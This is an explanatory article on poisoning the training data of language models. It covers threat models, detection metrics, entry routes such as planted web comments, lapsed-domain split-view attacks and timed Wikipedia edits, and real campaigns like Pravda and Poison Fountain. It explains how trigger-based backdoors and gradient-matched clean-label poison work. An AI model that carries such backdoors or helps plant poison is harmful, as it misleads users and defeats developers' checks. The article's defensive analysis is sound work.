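# Data poisoning of training corpora: how it works, the Tay chatbot episode, and detection by gradients and behavioural divergence

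## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model does what an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, either by adding examples or by altering existing ones. It dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail padded with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have the problem on a bigger scale because developers gather much of their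 training text from the open internet. How often anyone attacks them this way is unknown. Vectra AI searched industry surveys for its *Data poisoning* and found no figure.

Many security teams use another definition, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks the main risks to software. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranked poisoning fourth, as *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August, and poisoning is now fifth, labelled LLM05:2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The drop means little, because it happened when excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its job needs) rose from sixth to third, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*.

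The entry's scope matters more than its rank. Its opening line, as quoted by Vectra AI, covers cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". That includes accidents and tampered model files. According to HackerDNA, it also includes documents that a model looks up while answering. NIST's narrower definition is more useful for someone protecting a training pipeline, because each of those other problems enters by a different route and needs a different fix.

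### Near relations

In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that a finished model reads, such as a web page that an assistant summarises, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues trace this to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as a command. Prompt injection does not change the training data or the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers set by training, and its effect usually ends with the session.

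Many assistants also fetch documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can edit the document store can steer the answers without changing the model. In PoisonedRAG, an experiment described by Vectra AI, researchers added five texts per target question to a store of millions and got the answer they wanted 90 percent of the time, though deleting those texts ends the attack.

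Memory poisoning targets the notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that an attacker plants a false fact once and the assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. The attack still leaves the model's weights unchanged, and clearing the memory removes the fault.

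Model poisoning does change the weights, but directly. The distinction is worth keeping because the research literature blurs it. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found some researchers using "poisoning" only for tampered data and others using it for a whole model that the attacker trained and then handed over. In data poisoning the victim runs the training, with the victim's own code, on data that someone else has spoiled. A company that screens its training data perfectly can still download a poisoned model. (The file may also contain ordinary malware that runs on loading, which is a third problem again.)

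These distinctions hold only while the text stays where the attacker put it. Once a company collects chat logs or stored documents to train its next version, an injected instruction becomes a training example. Deleting it is then not enough, and the company has to check the data again and retrain, or replace the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as updating itself on its conversations, and they count its case as the first real-world poisoning attack.

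### How a language model learns from an example

Training corrects a model repeatedly in small steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1.

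The software then works out how fast the loss would change if each parameter (another word for a weight) alone rose slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. It gives the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so the software moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. How far they move depends on the step size, usually written η. The software then repeats the process with the next batch of text, without checking who wrote it or whether it is true.

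Developers train a language model in stages. They first pre-train it on an enormous amount of raw internet text of low average quality. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with ideal answers. In learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and developers adjust the language model toward answers that score well. Researchers have shown poisoning at the later stages too, where companies may gather examples and comparisons from many people.

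### The one-step rule

Methods that screen training data by gradients rely on a simple way to calculate how much a single small training step on one text changes what the model does with another.

Write θ for the full list of parameters, L(x, θ) for the loss on item x, and g(x) for the gradient of that loss at the current parameters. One training step on an example z moves the parameters from θ to

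θ′ = θ − η g(z)

Now take a test item t that played no part in the step. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly a straight slope, so the change in the loss on t is close to its gradient multiplied by the move, parameter by parameter, and added up:

L(t, θ′) − L(t, θ) ≈ ⟨g(t), θ′ − θ⟩ = −η ⟨g(t), g(z)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. If it is positive, training on z lowers the loss on t, which makes the model more likely to produce t. A negative inner product has the opposite effect.

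Suppose a model has only two parameters. Let t be a question about a router's security, paired with the glowing answer the router's maker would like people to read. The loss on that answer is 2.00, which corresponds to a probability of 13.5 percent, and the gradient of the loss is (2, 1). The step size is 0.01.

A planted forum post has the gradient (3, 1), which is aligned with the gradient for t. Their inner product is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, so one step on the post changes the loss on t by about −0.01 × 7 = −0.07. The loss falls to 1.93 and the probability of the glowing answer rises to 14.5 percent. A critical review has the opposed gradient (−1, −3). Its inner product with the gradient for t is −2 − 3 = −5, so a step on the review raises the loss by about 0.05 and lowers the probability to 12.9 percent. The arithmetic is the same for a real model, whose gradients have billions of entries.

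The rule is an approximation. It ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters more as steps get longer. It describes plain gradient descent, whereas most language-model training uses optimisers that rescale each parameter's update. In a batch, each example contributes only part of the update. The rule also becomes less accurate as training continues because the gradients change, so an example that looks harmless at one point may have a large effect at another.

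A more awkward limit for a defender is that the formula needs a t. A defender who already suspects the glowing router answer can rank every training example by how strongly it pushes the model toward that answer, but one who has no idea what the attacker wants has no t to use. The attacker knows t, and Vassilev and colleagues list several published attacks that use gradient alignment to make poison more effective.

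### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and must hide

A threat model describes the attacker a defence is supposed to stop. For poisoning, it consists of the answers to four questions, and without them a claim that a pipeline is "protected" means little.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property under attack. An attacker may want to make the system useless (availability), make it produce outputs the attacker chooses (integrity), extract private information, or get around the developer's limits on its use. For language models, their examples include a coding assistant that suggests insecure code and a phrase that unlocks forbidden answers.

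Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing more than an ordinary user. Many cases fall in between. Researchers study the white-box case because it is the worst one, but this affects the published results. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which an outsider seldom would.

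Defenders have the most influence over which data an attacker can write to. One attacker may control whole documents in a web crawl. Another can submit examples but can't control the labels or answers that reviewers attach to them, and so is limited to clean-label poisoning, which uses examples whose answers look correct to a human. The share of the data an attacker can reach and the stage of training at which that data enters also matter.

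Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker must hide. Fendley and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concealment that papers often group under "stealth". The poisoned examples may have to get past a filter or a human reader. The finished model may have to pass an inspection. Its performance on normal inputs may also have to stay close to that of a clean model, so that nobody thinks to inspect it. An attacker who only wants to ruin a rival's product doesn't need the third.

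That difference divides indiscriminate poisoning from backdoors. Indiscriminate poisoning changes behaviour on ordinary inputs. In the classifiers that *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) surveys, the attacker tries to raise the error rate across the board. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a style or a topic. (Targeted poisoning, which the survey lists separately, changes the output on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.)

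Vassilev and colleagues argue that indiscriminate attacks are usually easy to notice because routine monitoring detects the drop in accuracy. This argument is more persuasive for a spam filter than for a language model. Vectra AI points to a *Nature Medicine* study in which models trained on planted medical misinformation produced more harmful text, yet matched clean models on the standard benchmarks. Routine tests catch indiscriminate poisoning only if they cover the behaviour it changed. Even a test on the right subject can miss a backdoor, because the backdoor activates only when the prompt contains its trigger.

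Vassilev and colleagues also write that backdoors require the attacker to control the model's later input as well as its training data. That is true when the trigger is something the attacker adds, such as a sticker on a photograph. But if the trigger is a topic, such as a politician's name, ordinary users will supply it themselves.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, 100 of which are poisoned, for a poison rate of 1 percent. A detector gives every example a suspicion score, and staff flag the ones with high scores. Separately, a tester trains a model on all 10,000 examples and tries it on 400 prompts.

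| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| High score (flagged) | 80 | 198 |
| Middle score | 15 | 1,980 |
| Low score | 5 | 7,722 |
| All training examples | 100 | 9,900 |
| Test prompts that drew the attacker's output | 170 of 200 with the trigger | 2 of 200 without it |

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Here it is 170 out of 200 inputs with the trigger, or 85 percent. It should be reported with the rate for inputs without the trigger, which is 1 percent, because a model that gave the attacker's chosen output for every input would also have a high attack success rate.

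The other measures describe the detector. Recall is the share of the poison that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poison, here 80 of 278, or only 29 percent.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. If the same 100 poisoned examples were in a set of a million, the detector would still have 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate, but it would raise about 20,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to open about 250 flagged examples to find one that is poisoned, which makes a 2 percent false positive rate close to useless at the scale of pre-training.

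AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. In the table, this probability is 99 percent for a high-scoring poisoned example, 88 percent for a middle-scoring one and 39 percent for a low-scoring one. Weighting these by 80, 15 and 5 gives an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

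So the detector's precision is 29 percent on the smaller set and 0.4 percent on the larger one, although its AUC would be 0.94 on both. For a large corpus, a more useful measure is recall at a false positive rate low enough for people to check the flagged examples. Even then, the detector has missed 20 poisoned examples. To find out whether 20 are enough to plant the behaviour, the company would have to retrain without the flagged examples and measure the attack success rate again.

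## Finding who can write into the training data

Poison is easier to find when the defender knows where it could have entered. A defender can work this out with a simple table that lists, for each source of training data, who can write to it, when the pipeline copies it, whether anyone checks the copy, and how much weight it gets. The date matters because most sources keep changing, and a page that looked harmless to a reviewer in March may have changed by the time the pipeline copies it in May. Weight matters because developers often train on a trusted source several times, so a sentence there affects the model more than the same sentence on an obscure website.

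Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues for starting this work while people are still building the dataset, not only when the model is ready to deploy. The aim is to know where the data came from, how it got into the system and how much confidence it deserves. Hershkovitz doesn't expect anyone to trust their data completely.

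### Web crawls

Most pre-training text comes from crawls of the open web. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, releases a new crawl each month with roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Website owners can add text to the archive through their pages. Strangers can too, because many owners let them comment and the crawler saves the comments along with the article.

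Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found them on 3.4 percent. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in the saved copies with planted question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. They then ran the copies through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Rule-based filters for things like length and repetition then passed 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter accepted 40.4 percent of those as English, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the remainder. Together the filters let through 5.5 percent. Multiplying the three stages gives

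0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Someone who commented on every page that takes comments could get planted text into the corpus through about 0.13 percent of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues note that all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of the raw crawl and the second is a share of the finished corpus, but comments are clearly not a negligible way to get text into the corpus. The filters also remove pages for reasons that have little to do with poison. About 7.2 percent of ordinary comments passed the filters, and the researchers found no significant difference between that rate and the rate for planted comments.

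They also estimated how many pages an attacker would have to try. Earlier work had planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and at these odds, getting that many into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if the attacker skipped pages with no comments. The true number is probably higher than 6,300 by an unknown amount, because a page that displays comments may still require a login or have a moderator, and the saved copies don't show such protections.

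Other ways of getting text onto someone else's page work less well. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts. Most advertisements are loaded by scripts, so Graf and colleagues ruled out ads as a route. For the same reason, Common Crawl missed most of the content from Glassbridge, a network of sites that Chinese PR firms use to spread state media. DFRLab checked several Glassbridge pages in Common Crawl and found no article text. A developer whose crawler runs scripts would have to fill in that row of the inventory differently.

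Poisoned text that reaches the corpus may still have little effect on the model people end up using. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.01 percent of the tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the promoted company in 71 percent of tests, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. The gap between the two models shrank from almost 19 percentage points to about 3 after fine-tuning on clean data.

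### Public datasets and Wikipedia snapshots

An attacker who posts comments can't be sure that a crawler will pick them up. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes that depend less on chance.

One attack is called split-view poisoning. Many image datasets are too big or too legally risky to hand out as files, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions and each user downloads the pictures. The pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve new content at the old addresses, so later users download something the maintainer never saw.

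In 2023 it often cost no more than $60 a year to control 0.01 percent of a dataset this way. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. New datasets were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, someone with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images, because the maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the images.

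To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains, returned error messages in place of pictures, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures per target. The model mislabelled the chosen picture as they intended for 60 percent of the targets. They then searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a squatter showing advertisements.

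The other route, frontrunning, is to make a malicious edit just before a snapshot captures the article. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, twice a month for the English edition at the time of the study. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes keeps it permanently. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate, in most cases to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues combined this with records of how quickly editors undo changes and estimated that 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

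The researchers made no edits to test this. They concede that bans and limits on editing would stop anyone from poisoning so much of Wikipedia, so 6.5 percent is better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds. That chance matters more for models that rely heavily on Wikipedia. The site supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later training corpus. Non-English datasets tend to rely on it more than English ones do.

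These prices and percentages are now out of date, and some maintainers have acted on them. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The most popular download tool now has an option to check the hashes. Both steps are voluntary, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version came without hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, but the 2024 version of the paper records no change to the snapshots. A team that trains on the snapshots should find out how Wikimedia makes the current ones.

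### Fine-tuning data and synthetic data

Fine-tuning sets are small and people write them on purpose, which makes them look safer than a crawl. But someone who writes for one has far more control than a commenter. A contractor who produces model answers often chooses every word of them, and no extraction step or quality filter is likely to throw away good, fluent work. Hershkovitz counts insiders and annotation pipelines among the plausible routes. For bought data, the inventory needs the vendor's name and also a record of which worker wrote which example, because without it a company that catches one bad contractor can't find the rest of that person's work. (A company that trains on its users' conversations has given every user write access.)

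Outsiders can also influence synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. That model may have learned from poisoned data, and developers often have it rewrite existing web pages, which may also be poisoned. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed cruder attacks, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived with their meaning intact. Rewriting also hides the origin of a claim, because the new text no longer resembles the page it came from. The inventory should therefore record which model and version generated the text and which documents it worked from.

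### Attempts in the wild

Some people trying to poison AI models are open about it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that wants to feed future systems enough bad material to make them less useful.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, is among the more organised efforts. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and the links lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty computer code. An anonymous insider told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. The project says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore does not report that it has damaged any model, and leaves open how many sites will take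 part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the material.

The Reddit group r/poison has influenced an AI system's output, though not by altering a trained model. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported in August that the group had gained 46,000 followers since January, and that coordinated posts had led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to tell users, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. Such summaries draw on pages the search has just found, and this one returned to normal after a while, as one would expect if the fault lay in the search results rather than the model's weights. AdNews, however, writes that the language model "absorbed" the claim. Reddit has taken no action against the group. A spokesperson, who called it r/poisonai, said it was clearly satire.

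The Pravda network is a much bigger operation, made up of pro-Kremlin websites in many languages. It had more than 190 sites when the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. Several groups of researchers believe the articles are meant for machines to read, and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

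Reports about Pravda often confuse training with search. Meduza titled its 2025 article *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, but NewsGuard, whose study the article covered, wrote that Pravda infiltrates "the retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning what they look up.

NewsGuard had found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study, reported a far lower rate. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers, of which 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions on subjects that mainstream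 outlets hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because their searches found nothing better.

That explanation fits the citations well, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign by Pravda. A network that publishes millions of articles will have the most effect where nobody else has written anything, so both the gap in coverage and a campaign could be part of the cause. More recent evidence also suggests that search is the weak spot. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

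None of this shows whether Pravda's text has got into any model's weights. DFRLab came closest to testing it. In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would continue with the rest. For a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, it did so almost word for word. The model did not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, so finding a site in a crawl is weak evidence that its text is in a model.

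The test was impossible for Pravda, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. DFRLab still concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result shows that Russian state media reached a model's training data and that the model memorised some of it. It doesn't show that Llama would repeat the claim to someone who asked about it. As of DFRLab's audit, there was good evidence that Pravda material had reached search answers and a public crawl, but none that it had altered a trained model.

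### What the entry controls miss

Hashes give complete protection against split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed them before the attack and the user checks them. They don't help if the file was already bad when the maintainer first saw it. Checking hashes also discards many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images with what was online in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still available, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. This loss of data helps explain why many users leave the check off. A looser fingerprint that tolerates such changes would keep more of the data, but attackers can fool it.

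Wikimedia could counter frontrunning by copying articles in random order over a whole day. An attacker would then have to keep a malicious edit in place for much longer. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect 89.5 percent of articles, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. A more thorough fix is to delay the release of each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Both measures depend on someone noticing the edit, so they work less well on articles that get little attention and in languages with few moderators, and they don't stop malicious edits that look legitimate.

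Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. Gnauck is a member of the group. The edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, so they aren't poisoning. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 118 of the group's passages mixed with 118 random ones from Wikipedia. In each of five runs, the ten passages with the most influence on animal-welfare questions all came from the group.

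That result is less striking than it sounds, because the random passages were about other things and almost any text on animal welfare would probably have ranked highest. The study also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a user. The more useful lesson for a defender is that someone with worse motives could edit just as carefully, and neither a hash nor a random snapshot time would keep those edits out.

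Provenance records list where each item came from and how it entered the dataset. They make it possible to remove a source found to be bad, but they don't show which sources are bad. They can also be misleading. A domain can change owners without changing its name, and if a record lists only a page's address, a stranger's comment on a respected newspaper's site will appear to come from the newspaper. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments before extracting a page's text or filtering them separately. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and comparing successive crawls of the same page to flag new comments. They haven't tested these proposals.

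The crudest control is to exclude whole sources. The developers of TildeOpen left out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered their Russian-language data by topic. They believe nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before. But a blocklist covers only the sites it names, and Pravda mostly republishes material that appears elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found that some Wikipedia articles link to Pravda sites as sources, so a developer who blocks every Pravda domain could still train on a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one.

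### An example inventory

Suppose a company pre-trains a model on 1,000 billion tokens and then fine-tunes it on 40,000 examples. Its inventory might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | When the company copies it | Check on the copy | Weight | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, commenters, buyers of lapsed domains | Once, from the March release | Hash of the download; quality filter | 980 billion tokens, read once (98% of pre-training) | Comments mixed in with articles |
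| Wikipedia snapshot | Anyone, until an editor undoes the change | Once, from the March 1 snapshot | Hash of the download | 5 billion tokens, read four times (2% of pre-training) | Keeps vandalism that editors removed on March 2 |
| Purchased answers | 60 contractors and the vendor's staff | Monthly deliveries | Staff read one answer in 20 | 30,000 examples (75% of fine-tuning) | No record of who wrote which answer |
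| Synthetic answers | The other model's developer, and anyone who could write to its training data or to the pages it rewrites | Generated once, in April | Format check only | 10,000 examples (25% of fine-tuning) | No link back to the original pages |

The company would do well to start with the purchased answers, because each contractor wrote about 500 of them with no filtering, and the vendor can probably label every answer with its writer at little cost. For Wikipedia, the company can compare its copy with a later snapshot and drop any text that editors have since removed. For the synthetic answers, it needs a list of the pages they were based on, which is easy to save while the other model generates them and very hard to reconstruct afterwards. The web crawl will take the most work, because the company has to change its extraction software to separate comments from articles, and even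 then it can't vet the site owners.

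## How poisoned examples change a model

Training software handles a poisoned example like any other. The example's effect on the model depends on what the attacker put into it and on the clean examples around it. Poisoned examples can look harmless even to an expert, though some are obvious to anyone who reads them.

### False labels

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. For example, a spam filter might score each message for spam-like wording, average the scores for normal mail and spam separately, and set its boundary midway between the two averages. If ten normal messages average 2 and ten spam messages average 8, the boundary is 5, and the filter blocks any message that scores higher.

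An attacker now adds five messages that score 14 and labels them normal. The new average for normal mail is

(10 × 2 + 5 × 14) / 15 = 6

and the boundary moves to (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. Spam that scores 6 gets through. The filter still blocks messages that score 14, so it hasn't learned to accept mail like the planted messages. They only dragged the average upward.

The five poisoned messages are easy to spot in the data because they are among the most spam-like in the set but are labelled "normal", and the finished filter classifies all five as spam. The attacker could use less extreme messages but would need more of them. Moving the boundary to 7 takes twenty messages that score 8. A filter that used medians instead of averages would resist the five messages, because the middle one of the fifteen scores would still belong to a genuine message, but it would not resist the twenty, because they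 outnumber the genuine ones.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, note that label flipping lowers a model's overall performance. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe an earlier attack on a jointly trained model. The attacker poisoned 10 percent of the data and made the model misclassify one class 99 percent of the time. They point out that an ordinary accuracy check would probably have exposed the attack.

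### Backdoors

Gu and colleagues designed their attack to pass that check. They trained an image classifier on US road signs, including pictures of stop signs with a small sticker that were labelled as speed limits. The finished model classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1 percent. These were small image classifiers from 2017, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The attacker in their scenario also ran the training, so this was model poisoning. But they planted the backdoor mainly by adding examples, a method that also applies to data poisoning.

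Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example in text. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly (Lima), even though the user often suggests a wrong answer (Quito). In the poisoned examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. After training, the model repeats the user's mistake almost every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it answers about 88 percent of questions correctly, which is no worse than before.

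The model stays accurate on ordinary questions because it also trains on clean examples. A training step on a poisoned example makes "Quito" more likely. If it did so for every question about Peru, the loss on the clean examples would rise, and later steps on those examples would undo the change. Only the phrase distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so training can lower the loss on both by making the answer depend on the phrase.

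Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks, one that does the normal task and one that looks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. In real models, the backdoor and the normal task can share components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with a backdoor, planted during pre-training, that makes them switch languages. It compared the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that respond to the trigger with those that set the output language in normal use. Judging by the overlap scores, three to six of the top ten heads were the same. A defender therefore can't count on finding separate backdoor components to remove.

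How visible the poison is depends mostly on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists triggers made of words, phrases, styles, a few altered characters, grammatical patterns or logical conditions. A reviewer who sorted the examples by their opening words would soon find "Quartz ledger:" and notice the wrong answers that follow it, but a grammatical pattern has no fixed string to search for. Fendley and colleagues add that an attacker could also poison a dataset by deleting words or whole examples, a method researchers have hardly studied. Deletion would leave no inserted text for an inspector to find.

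### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger, because a model learns the trigger by contrast with examples that lack it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with a small network that already recognised handwritten digits. They put a white patch in one corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all 7, and trained the network further on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then added the patch to pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8 percent of them as 7. Every 0 to 4 in this round of training had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to label those digits 7 without relying on the patch.

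When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, that shortcut stopped working and the rate rose to 60.5 percent. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2 percent, so the amount of extra data didn't cause the rise.

They got a similar result with text. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so no example contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. Now the copy answered 72 percent of Michael's everyday questions in German, and everyone else's in English. (Researchers call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait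 from another model's unrelated output. It seems to require that both models start from the same weights.)

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple regression model. Let L be the strength of the planted behaviour, from 0 to 1, when the trigger appears in an unrelated prompt. Write P for the number of poisoned examples, N for the number of clean ones, and q for how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. Then

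L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qN))

The constants a and b represent the influence of the model's existing tendencies, as if training included a number a of extra task examples and a number b of extra trigger examples, all without the behaviour. The researchers set a to 50 and b to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. With unrelated clean data, q is zero and L stays at 0.03 however much the developer adds.

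The researchers picked the constants by hand, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 percent means little. The overall pattern is more convincing. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general chat data, and also when they removed the users' names from every example, which left nothing to mark the poisoned ones.

A defender who checks a suspicious batch by training a test model on it alone may miss a backdoor, because the backdoor may form only after the company mixes the batch into its main dataset. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing marks that identify a source, such as unique templates, before combining data from several sources. They haven't tested this, and their experiments cover only the digit network and the fine-tuning of two small language models.

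### Clean labels and gradient matching

Clean-label poison contains no wrong label for a reviewer to find, but it is harder to make. If a picture of a dog carries a trigger and the correct label "dog", the model can learn the label from the dog and ignore the trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier solution for images, which weakens the picture's natural features so that the model has to rely on the trigger. For text, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* calls clean-label backdoors more difficult and less explored.

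Gradient matching avoids the problem by using the one-step rule directly. The attacker chooses a target example t, such as a particular photograph with a wrong label. Training on t would produce the result the attacker wants, but a reviewer might spot it. So the attacker looks for a harmless-looking example z whose gradient points the same way as the gradient of t. A training step on z then moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on t would.

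The usual measure of the match is cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients:

cos = ⟨g(t), g(z)⟩ / (‖g(t)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

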